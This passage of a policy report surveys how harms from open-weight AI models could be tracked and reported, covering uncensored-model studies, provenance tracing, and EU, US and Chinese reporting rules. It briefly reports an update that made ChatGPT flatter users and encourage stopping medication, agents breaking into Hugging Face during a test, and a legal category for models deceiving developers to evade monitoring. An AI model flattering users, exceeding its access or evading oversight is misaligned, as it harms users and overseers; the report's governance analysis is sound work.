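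A developer that checks only its own page's download figures may miss much of its model's spread, because other people publish copies. Among models created that year, 16.4% of downloads came from one account that republishes other developers' models for LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, compared with 9.6% from DeepSeek's own account.

Longpre and colleagues can credit downloads of a derivative model either to the person who made it or to the developer of the base model. The right choice for estimating exposure to a fault depends on whether the fault came from the base model or from later fine-tuning.

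### Models with their safeguards removed

Two studies have tried to count uncensored models. Many of these models have names or descriptions that mention their lack of safeguards, so researchers can search for them.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a September 2026 study by the AI security company 10a Labs, found 17,727 candidate repositories (the folders in which people publish models and data) on Hugging Face. The researchers used 55 search terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the candidates and rejected 30.3% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, consisted of 3,471 original models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets.

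That is about 2.4 copies per original, but one producer skews the average. Its 192 originals led to about 1,800 of the copies, and without that producer the average is 1.9.

Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of them runs a much larger conversion service and copies uncensored models only incidentally. Another has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it had published. 10a Labs says other people's copies of these models survive, but does not say how many.

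The researchers also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use an uncensored model, recommend one or select one by default. They classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The malicious category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include lawful sexual fiction. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators. The applications averaged about seven GitHub stars, so many may have few users, although stars are a poor measure of use.

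These counts have an unknown margin of error. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications against human judgments or measured how many relevant models the search missed. The search did not cover private repositories, models on ModelScope or files that people pass directly to each other. It could also have missed modified models with innocuous names.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, had earlier found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face. The difference between the two totals does not measure growth, because the studies searched and counted differently:

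| | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to 9 September 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Search method | Keywords, then rules about the type of model | Keywords and known accounts, then GPT-5 |
| Repositories | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| Originals and copies | Counted together | Counted separately |
| Total downloads | 43.1 million | Not given |
| Concentration | Five accounts had 61% of downloads | Three accounts made 52% of copies |

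Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which may have brought in models whose safeguards nobody had deliberately removed. The paper's abstract also attributes 60% of downloads to the top 5% of accounts, while the results section attributes them to the top five accounts. Since 5% of the 1,303 accounts would be about 65, the results section describes a much more concentrated market.

Both studies find that a few accounts do most of the distribution, and the same account ranks first in both. Sokhansanj saw growth slowing by August 2025. 10a Labs found that production of originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after November 2025, but Sokhansanj's study had ended by then, so the two findings are compatible.

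New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and this growth began to speed up before the surge in new models. The number of uncensored models is therefore a poor guide to how many developers build on them, and probably a worse one to how many people use them.

Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the modified models with 50 unsafe requests. On average, the models complied with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The 20 were not a random sample, so the result can't show what share of the 8,608 would behave this way.

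These figures also don't show that anyone used the models to hurt somebody. Downloads and repositories measure availability, and a download by a novelist writing a villain counts the same as one by a fraudster. The 43.1 million downloads are only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Host logs and exposed servers

Companies that host open-weight models may have the most detailed records of their use. A host that keeps its logs could estimate how many dangerous answers a model gives per million requests, but no host appears to have published such a study. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, publishes usage rankings. Longpre and colleagues considered using these rankings, but found that OpenRouter had a limited selection of models and users, and that its figures were skewed towards models without a programming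 interface elsewhere.

Even complete host logs would probably contain little about uncensored models. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025. A few companies host them, including Venice.ai, which commissioned one and sells access to its service. But 43% of the applications in the 10a Labs study mention Ollama, a program and model registry for running models on your own computer.

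Internet scans could reach some of this private hardware. A person who runs a model on a server may leave the server open to the internet by mistake, as some of the hacking groups that CrowdStrike studied did. Researchers can send a request to many internet addresses and see which ones respond. Depending on the software, the response may include the names of the installed models.

Such a scan finds badly configured servers, whose operators and uses may differ from those of other private machines. An installed model may be idle, and its owner may have renamed it. Researchers who read people's prompts would intrude on users who had misconfigured a server but done nothing wrong.

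### Tracing a file or an output to its source

Tracing a model is easiest for someone who has the file. 10a Labs identified the origin of about 94% of the repositories it studied, partly by using what uploaders declared about their models, but these declarations are voluntary and easy to falsify.

Researchers can also compare two models' weights to test whether they were trained independently. Casper and colleagues say that this takes little computation for one pair of models, but that mapping a whole hub would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive each day. Existing methods deal mainly with derivatives of a single parent, and have trouble with merged models, models trained to imitate another model's outputs (distillation), and deliberate attempts to hide a model's origin.

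Errors also matter more at that scale. If a test wrongly matched unrelated models 0.1% of the time, checking two million of them against one base model would produce about 2,000 false matches. An investigator comparing one suspicious file with ten plausible base models would be far less likely to get a false match.

A harm report is more likely to contain an output, such as an image or a saved answer, than the model file that produced it. An output can reveal its source if it carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that a detector can recognise. Users can turn off or strip out some watermarks, and Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can also become undetectable after the model is compressed, fine-tuned, merged or pruned (has parts of its network removed). About two thirds of the repositories in the 10a Labs study were compressed copies, so people who only want a model to fit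 on a laptop may accidentally destroy its watermark.

Marks that identify the model file can be harder to remove. One method adds a faint pattern of noise across the weights and has been fairly robust in tests. Distillation or a combination of changes may still defeat it, and no standard test measures how well different marks survive realistic sequences of changes.

Developers also have to add these marks before release, and few say that they do. Casper and colleagues examined documentation for 16 prominent families of open-weight models and found no mention of provenance methods, though some developers may have used them without saying so. At present, investigators can often trace a derivative if its maker discloses its source, but they may be unable to trace an output from a compressed and fine-tuned copy.

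Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, explain how watermarks could help in cases of sexual abuse imagery. If police find a watermarked image on a seized computer, the mark can show which model produced it. Together with other evidence, such as a copy of the model on the same computer, this may help establish that the owner made the image rather than downloaded it. The watermark could also show the developer that people are sharing abusive images made with its model, but not that somebody is making them in private.

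Tracing an image to its source may also mean identifying two files, because people can combine a general image model with a small add-on that adapts it to depict a particular person. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found 35,000 add-ons on public hubs capable of producing non-consensual images of individuals. A watermark might identify the general model but not the add-on that made the person easy to depict.

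A woman may suspect, from a model's name and description, that somebody trained it to produce intimate images of her. Staff at the hub hosting the model could check by generating images, but that might create new intimate images of her. Researchers are developing methods that examine the model without generating anything. So far these methods can identify models that specialise in a type of abusive content, but they cannot reliably identify models of one person.

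Researchers can learn things from monitoring forums that they can't learn from tracing files. Mai and colleagues cite a study of 4chan, an anonymous message board, in which 55.8% of the people targeted for AI-generated nude images were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. The samples may differ, but the increase is large and suggests that users have shifted toward targeting people they know. Researchers lose this kind of evidence when users move to private channels.

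### Privacy and lawful users

Many people run models on their own computers because they don't want a company to see what they type. Software that sent their prompts to the developer would provide the missing usage data but would also remove one of the main reasons to use an open-weight model. Offenders could switch to software that doesn't send prompts, so the developer would mostly be observing lawful users.

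Monitoring downloads is less intrusive but can still cast suspicion on many innocent people. Suppose 100,000 people download uncensored models and one in a thousand intends to commit a crime. A list of downloaders would contain 100 would-be offenders and 99,900 other people. A would-be offender could also stay off the list by getting a copy from a friend. Some developers ask for contact details before a download, but Sokhansanj points out that copies uploaded by other people may be available without them.

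Sentinel produces statistics without collecting everyone's records in one place. Each insurer keeps its own patient data, runs a standard program that the operations centre sends out, and returns only summary results. Hubs and hosts could answer questions about a model in a similar way. Longpre and colleagues already publish weekly download totals without naming who downloaded the models. Very small totals would need extra care because they might identify individual users of a little-used model.

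People may also want to use such records for something other than their original purpose. Seitz and Tahir (2026), in *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans’ Medical Records for Clues*, report that the US health secretary wants to search millions of people's health data for clues about autism and vaccines, and is seeking the data from organisations that help health systems share medical records. A central archive of people's prompts could attract similar interest. This is a reason for any proposal that would have hubs or hosts report to governments to request totals rather than individual records.

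The simplest way to measure private offline use may be to survey people. Alatawi and Hansen estimated drug use from surveys of outpatient care, and an anonymous survey of the general population could similarly ask who runs models at home and what for. If 1% of adults did so, a random sample of 10,000 would typically give an estimate between about 0.8% and 1.2%. Few people would admit to fraud, so a survey would measure ordinary use better than misuse. Some respondents also would not know which model their software uses.

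## Reporting duties and channels that exist now

A developer could learn a good deal from these sources, but it needs a reason to consult them. A law can require a developer to report only the harms it already knows about, or to look for harms as well. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because a developer without usage logs may not know of any harms to report.

### The European duty

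The European Union has the most complete rules. Article 55 of its AI Act, *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, covers general-purpose models capable and widespread enough to affect public health, safety or society as a whole. The provider of such a model, normally its developer, must "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. It must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and to national authorities where appropriate.

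According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

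Drug regulators' definition of a serious event covers only the first of these. The AI Act's definition also covers violations of fundamental rights, so recruitment software that discriminated against job applicants could qualify. The Act's definition does not cover near misses, in which harm could have happened but did not.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing it a year later, as *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

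Publishing a model's weights does not remove the duty to report under Article 55. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they have systemic risk. Many open-weight models are too small or too weak to be in that category. The LAMEHUG malware used a 32-billion-parameter coding model that people can run on a single powerful computer. If a model like that does not legally count as having systemic risk, Article 55 does not require its developer to report an attack that uses it, even if the attack is widely publicized.

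Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a powerful model's safeguards might be enough. Whoever removed them would then have to track serious incidents involving the uncensored version, but that person may be anonymous and is unlikely to do so.

### What the Code of Practice adds

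The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides some of the detail missing from Article 55 on how a provider should keep track of incidents. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show the AI Office that it complies with Article 55 in another adequate way. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on incidents.

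Companies that sign this chapter must look for harm by reviewing outside sources, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and by carrying out "appropriate" monitoring after release. The Code's examples of monitoring include collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, paying people who find flaws, and checking software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do all of this without access to users' computers.

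But the Code sets no minimum for monitoring. Signatories must consider the example methods but need not adopt them all, and a company could argue that an occasional news search is appropriate. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that the Code does not specify how to analyse monitoring data.

The Code also requires each signatory company to make it easier for downstream developers, people who modify the model, users and other third parties to report serious incidents to the company or to the authorities. Companies do this by telling those people about direct reporting channels, "if available". A company that has a channel must publicise it, but this wording does not clearly require a company without one to set one up.

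Such channels are useful even to companies with complete logs. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer that cannot monitor its model presumably relies on people to report a much larger share of incidents.

The Code sets these deadlines for a first report:

| Consequence of the incident | Days after the company learns that its model was involved |
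|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

A company must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. Dunlop set a lower threshold when he asked British doctors to report any suspicion. The duty also depends on somebody identifying the model. If a derivative with a new name gives a user dangerous medical advice, the original developer may never learn enough for the reporting deadline to start.

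The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, what the company has done and what it recommends to the authorities. Later reports add an analysis of the causes, including the inputs that produced the harmful output. When a downloaded model fails, the user may be the only one who has those inputs. The Code allows for such gaps by having companies report to the best of their knowledge and record what they do not yet know.

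The company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the company has repaired the harm, if possible, and taken measures to assess and reduce the risk. For an open-weight model, publishing a corrected version might meet that test even though people keep using the faulty one.

Some companies may hesitate to report for fear of seeming to accept blame. The law firm act legal's guide, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, says the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Dunlop made doctors a similar promise, but some still don't report because they fear liability.

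### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation left Article 55 as it was but changed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents, normally to a national authority. The provider has 2 days to report an incident involving critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Since the amendment, a company that builds the system on its own general-purpose model reports to the AI Office instead, with some exceptions. The AI Office passes the information to the country where the company or its legal representative is based.

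A firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's open-weight model still reports to a national authority. If firms in ten countries found the same fault in the same model, their reports could go to ten different authorities. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act does not require anyone to combine these reports or the ones that model developers send to the AI Office. A pattern that would be obvious in one database could therefore go unnoticed.

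It is also unclear how much Article 73 currently requires. The amendment postponed the main obligations for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless counts Article 73 as already in force.

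The amendment also banned AI systems intended to produce sexual images of children or intimate images of real people without their consent, as well as systems that will foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Under the explanatory text, providers should correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them. The correction expected can depend on how a system is released, for example as open source, so a developer that cannot withdraw its model is not expected to do so.

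This ban does not require anyone to file incident reports, but it may encourage developers to accept complaints, because the explanatory text lists "notice and action mechanisms", which let people report abuse and have it dealt with, among the possible safeguards. However, a developer might also see complaints as a risk, because after receiving one it can no longer claim that it didn't know about the problem.

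### Reports filed under the European rules

Little is publicly known about the reports companies have filed, and what is known concerns OpenAI's closed models. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office already knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

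According to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, OpenAI had filed a serious incident report by early September 2026, but the AI Act may not have required it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act did require a report of that incident but might not require reports of similar incidents in future.

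These disagreements arose over incidents that a large company could investigate with its own records. An open-weight model would raise the further question of whether the developer knew that its model was involved. No Article 55 report about an open-weight model appears to have become public. This is weak evidence that no such incidents have occurred, especially since the Act does not require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives or disclose how many there are.

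### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes most open-weight models.

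Sidhu and colleagues list the law's four kinds of incident. The second column suggests how each might apply to a model that people can download:

| Critical safety incident | Application to a released model |
|---|---|
| Someone obtains, changes or steals the weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury | Probably none after release, since anyone may download the weights |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Applies if somebody traces the catastrophe to the model |
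| Loss of control of the model causes death or injury | Possible, but the developer never controlled the copies that others run |
| The model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially increases catastrophic risk | Possible while the developer is using the model, but downloaded copies have no developer monitoring to evade |

The fourth kind goes further than the European definition, because a developer must report the deception even if nobody has been hurt. SB 53 is otherwise much narrower. It would not cover a user who was poisoned after following a model's advice, a woman whose face appeared in a fake sexual image, or an applicant whom a model unfairly rejected.

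SB 53 gives large developers some responsibility for finding out about incidents, since they must publish a framework explaining how they identify and respond to them. Unlike the European Code, it does not list outside sources for developers to check, so a developer could comply with a framework designed mainly for its own hosted service.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so reporting does not depend entirely on the developer. The law does not require individual reports to be public, but from 2027 the Office must publish an anonymised summary each year. These summaries could provide the first official figures on AI incidents in the United States, although the law defines critical safety incidents so narrowly that the summaries may include very few.

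New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 2027. An earlier version tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, so it has the same gaps for open-weight models. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the two laws will apply to only a handful of developers.

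### China

Several of the largest open-weight developers are Chinese. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, describes two sets of Chinese rules in force since 2023. The first covers generative AI services. A provider that finds unlawful content must promptly remove it, retrain the model if necessary, and report it to the authorities. The provider must also report users who misuse the service. The second covers "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes, and requires providers to remove illegal or harmful material, keep records, and report the incident in good time.

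Mengesha and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that only the EU, California and New York mandated AI-specific incident reporting. They may have left out the Chinese rules because these mainly concern unlawful content rather than injuries or accidents. But the rules do require companies to report misuse, and the Future of Life Institute lists them for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI.

Both sets of rules are written for companies that operate a service. If someone misuses DeepSeek's chatbot, the company can see the conversation, remove the output and report the user, but when that person runs a DeepSeek model at home, the company has nothing to remove and does not know who the user is. The rules may therefore produce many reports about a company's chatbot and none about downloaded copies of the same model.

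TC260, a Chinese standards committee, addresses open-weight models more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Tse and colleagues, the framework recommends that model providers and open-source communities develop shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model. Tse and colleagues cite version 3.0, published in September 2026, although they call it version 2.0 in one passage. These recommendations would have developers inform users, but they do not provide a way for users to report harm to developers.

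### Twenty other jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues looked for incident-reporting rules in 20 jurisdictions that do not host a developer of the most capable models. The 20 include the EU but not the United States or China. Of the 105 records on serious incident reporting, 78 mark the absence of a rule and 27 are provisions that require or recommend some kind of report.

The 74% is a share of records, and one jurisdiction can account for several, so the share of jurisdictions without rules may differ. Eight jurisdictions have no reporting duty at all: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have none of their own but are subject to EU law.

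Many of the 27 provisions would be hard to enforce. Nineteen have no stated consequence for failing to report, and only six set a definite deadline. Some exist only in unpassed bills or voluntary guidance. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force outside the EU for AI model providers to report serious incidents.

Several countries instead place the duty on organisations that use AI. Brazilian courts must report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours. Under South Korea's voluntary guidelines, financial companies should tell their regulator immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system has occurred or may occur.

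This approach has an advantage for open-weight models because it does not require the developer to see how the model is used. A court or a bank should know which model it uses, and it can keep records of what the model did, even if it runs the model on its own computers. But the report goes to a regulator, so the developer may never hear about a fault that only it can correct in the next version.

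Some countries add AI to an existing reporting system. Two sets of guidelines from India's computer emergency agency include AI-related incidents among those that must be reported within six hours. An existing system already has staff and a known address, but its definition of harm was written for other problems. A channel for cyberattacks may not cover a chatbot that encourages suicide, because nobody has broken into a computer.

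Schwab and colleagues also found that every duty requires one organisation to report on what it controls. None requires anyone to combine reports from different providers or compare models, so no authority in the 20 jurisdictions is responsible for noticing that the same failure has appeared in several models. India's AI governance guidelines propose a national incident database where organisations could report without risking a penalty, but it is not yet operating.

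### Developers' and hubs' own channels

Most harms are not serious enough to trigger any of these duties, and most people who suffer them have no legal duty to report. They need a channel they can use by choice. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what was publicly known about incident reporting at eight AI companies, seven of which have released open-weight models:

| Developer | Open-weight models | What the institute found |
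|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama | No framework for reporting serious incidents. Quarterly reports cover its social platforms but not its most advanced AI models |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma | No such framework. The company aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | No such framework. The company regularly publishes accounts of how people misuse its services |
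| xAI | Older versions of Grok | No such framework. The company aims to be open about its risk policies but has not said whether it will publish reports of misuse |
| DeepSeek | V and R series | Subject to the Chinese rules on unlawful content and misuse |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Subject to the same Chinese rules |
| Z.AI | GLM | Subject to the same rules. The company also has an emergency plan and contacts for reaching government agencies within 24 hours |

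The entries for the American companies may be out of date, because SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish more about how they handle incidents. The comparison does not cover Mistral or Moonshot.

Most of the practices the institute describes depend on the company hosting its own model. OpenAI's misuse reports describe closing accounts and shutting down operations on its services, but people can run gpt-oss without an OpenAI account. Z.AI told the institute that it had tested its ability to roll back a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, but a rollback would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

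Some developers give users of downloaded models contacts for reporting problems. Meta's 2024 acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1 lists separate contacts for problems with the model, risky output, security flaws and policy violations. These are more helpful to a programmer who knows that Llama produced the output than to someone harmed by an app with a different name. The person reporting must also decide which of the four categories the problem fits.

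Hugging Face lets users report the models it hosts, and Lin and colleagues found that it has acted on such complaints. A hub can remove a derivative even if its maker is anonymous, which the original developer may be unable to do. However, the person reporting has to know that the derivative exists and where it is hosted, so a victim who has seen only its output, such as an image or a decision, is unlikely to use this route.

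People can also report to organisations independent of the developer. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository are public collections that accept submissions from anyone. The AI Incident Database publishes a leaderboard of the people who submit the most reports, which may motivate volunteers who enjoy searching the news but offers little to a victim who wants a harmful model corrected.

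A report sent to one company may reach others. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so it would not cover most individual injuries. The Future of Life Institute found few details about how companies use the agreement.

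None of the publications the institute lists gives the number of harm reports a developer has received about a released model. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether a channel receives no reports because the model is safe or because nobody knows the channel exists. They also cannot check whether the developer does anything with the reports.

Developers and governments acknowledge that released models are hard to monitor. Tse and colleagues cite Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* as an example of a developer admitting that the methods are underdeveloped. On developers' loss of visibility into how released models are used, they cite *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4). Mengesha and colleagues cite the same report for the broader claim that nobody has validated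 a method for monitoring any kind of AI after deployment. If that is right, the AI Office will struggle to prove that a developer's monitoring falls short of the "appropriate" monitoring that the European Code requires.

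## Which reporting arrangements could work for released models

Researchers have proposed AI reporting systems that would go further than these laws and channels. Most of the proposals cover AI in general, so some parts suit downloaded models better than others.

### The main proposals

Gailmard and colleagues would require core AI developers to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, and let everyone else report less serious problems voluntarily. They argue that a broad or vague duty would bring the authorities too many poor reports and encourage companies to comply only superficially. An agency could start with a narrow list and widen it with experience. The proposal would extend suitable existing systems, so reports about a faulty AI medical device would go to the FDA.

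They base this on 21 studies of American reporting systems and a comparison of 11 of these systems. The comparison describes each system's rules but can't show which rules lead people to report. They also concede that a narrow list could direct scarce resources towards more speculative harms. With open-weight models, the mandatory reports would come from developers, who see little of how people use a downloaded model, so most of the information would have to come from voluntary reports.

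Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed established incident reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and rail. They found that few systems both help an industry learn from its mistakes and hold companies accountable for them, since people are reluctant to report mistakes to an agency that can fine them. Governments may therefore need a separate system for each purpose.

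They also favour collecting reports from many kinds of people. One study they cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the American aviation regulator, compared with a median of 6% for drug reactions. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. The figure shows that severe underreporting isn't inevitable, though AI reporting is unlikely to do as well, because a bird strike is easy to recognise and often leaves evidence on the aircraft.

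Dai and colleagues propose pooling reports from ordinary people about one system and deciding in advance what pattern would trigger action. Their example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and encourage some to stop taking their medication. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues think the complaints worked partly because examples of flattery were funny and easy to share. Reddit posts about people developing spiritual delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT led to no comparable response. A formal reporting system would give such slow, private harms a better chance of being noticed. It could do the same for a downloaded model, although nobody could withdraw a version that people had already downloaded.

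Longpre led a 2025 proposal on flaw disclosure, in which people report faults they find, whether or not the faults have hurt anyone. Dai and colleagues say the proposal includes a sample workflow and a worksheet for describing the fault, but they object that flaw disclosure usually deals with faults one at a time, without looking for patterns. This matters less for open-weight models, since others can reproduce a fault from one good report. Flaw disclosure therefore seems better suited to security analysts, and pooled reports to the public.

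### Aviation's confidential reports

Many proposals for AI cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has collected voluntary reports of American aviation incidents and near misses since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation, but it has NASA run the system. NASA has no power over airlines or pilots, and it removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. According to a table by Gailmard and colleagues, a pilot who reports is also protected from having a flying certificate suspended.

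A pilot who has made a mistake therefore has a personal reason to report it. According to Wei and Heim, ASRS has received over two million reports, some with information that no other source had, and regularly alerts the industry to hazards. They also credit the FAA with involving the industry in the design from the start. This record is good evidence that pilots will use such a system, but weaker evidence that the system prevents accidents, because flying has become safer for many reasons and there is no similar country-sized group without the system to compare against.

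A copy of ASRS for American railways has done much worse, even though it is also confidential and run by NASA as a neutral operator. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would take part more readily, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. The incentives also differ, because a downstream developer whose product has hurt somebody may fear losing customers more than losing a licence. Confidentiality would help with that fear, but immunity from a regulator would not.

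### The chance of getting three reports

Suppose a released model causes 50 harms of the same kind, and an analyst will investigate after three reports. Let p be the chance that a given harm produces a report naming the model. If the harms produce reports independently of each other, then:

P(at least 3) = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ − 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹ − 1,225p²(1 − p)⁴⁸

If people report 6% of the harms (the median in the drug studies) and always name the model, the chance of at least three reports is about 58%. If only one report in five names the model, p falls to 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.012, and the chance falls to about 2%. All these inputs are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for open-weight models.

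| Scenario | Harms reported | Reports naming the model | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6% | 20% | 2% |
| Reporting doubles | 12% | 20% | 12% |
| Naming doubles | 6% | 40% | 12% |
| Both double | 12% | 40% | 43% |
| Reporting triples | 18% | 20% | 27% |
| Every report names the model | 6% | 100% | 58% |

Doubling either probability has the same effect because the two multiply, but they differ in how much they could improve. Education sessions, the best-supported way to increase reporting in medicine, roughly tripled it, usually for a few months. A similar increase here would raise the chance to 27%. The share of reports that name the model could rise fivefold from this starting point, which would raise the chance to 58%. If 80% of reports already named the model, that share could rise only a little, and encouraging people to report would matter more.

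Requiring fewer reports before an investigation also helps. If the harm is on a short list of events that an analyst investigates after a single report, the chance at the starting point rises from 2% to 45%.

### Who should report

People usually complain to the company they dealt with. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. For AI, that company is usually the one that runs the application. Requiring it to pass on serious complaints would probably achieve more than asking the public to find the model's developer.

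Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop with GitHub, gives developers, hosting services and application companies the main responsibility for reporting channels. People who adapt models have a supporting role. The cases in which investigators traced harm to open-weight models suggest adding security firms and victims' hotlines. The duties in this table are suggestions based on what each party can see:

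| Party | What it can see | Possible duty | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complaints, outside research, its own hosted service | Run a channel, report severe harms, publish how many reports it gets | Private use is out of sight |
| Hub | Complaints about uploads, declared base models, downloads | Take reports about any model it hosts and forward them | It sees files, not their use |
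| Host or application company | Complaints and often logs | Report severe harms and name the model | A report may cost it customers |
| Security firm | Attackers' tools and records | Tell the developer, at the latest on publication | Clients may want secrecy |
| Victims' hotline | People harmed by someone else's use | Record any clue to the model, with the victim's consent | There may be no clue |

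A voluntary agreement seems more suitable than a legal duty for the last two. Victims might not call a hotline that had to report every case.

### A shared intake and a model identifier

Splitting reports among organisations can hide a pattern of harm. Suppose every report about the 50 harms names the model, but each goes at random to one of five organisations that don't share reports. The chance that at least one of them receives three or more reports is about 11%, compared with 58% if all the reports go to a single organisation.

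The US Coast Guard runs a single contact point for incidents such as oil spills and railway accidents, and forwards each report to the right agency. An intake for AI reports could similarly forward each one to the derivative's maker, the base model's developer and the hub. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that reports should reach several developers because different models often share a weakness. For example, a prompt that gets round one model's safeguards may work on many others. The intake could withhold a dangerous prompt from developers who don't need it to fix their own models.

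Someone has to run and pay for a reporting system. Dai and colleagues point out that a company collecting reports about its own product may ignore the results, while independent projects often run out of money. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad. A publicly funded body with no power to punish, like NASA in aviation, would avoid the company's and the regulator's problems, though it would still depend on its budget.

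A harm report should identify the exact file by its hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. Identical copies have the same hash even if someone renames them, but almost any change to the contents produces a different one. A compressed copy has its own hash, so the report also needs to name the base model. A hub could keep a public table matching the hashes of its files to their declared base models.

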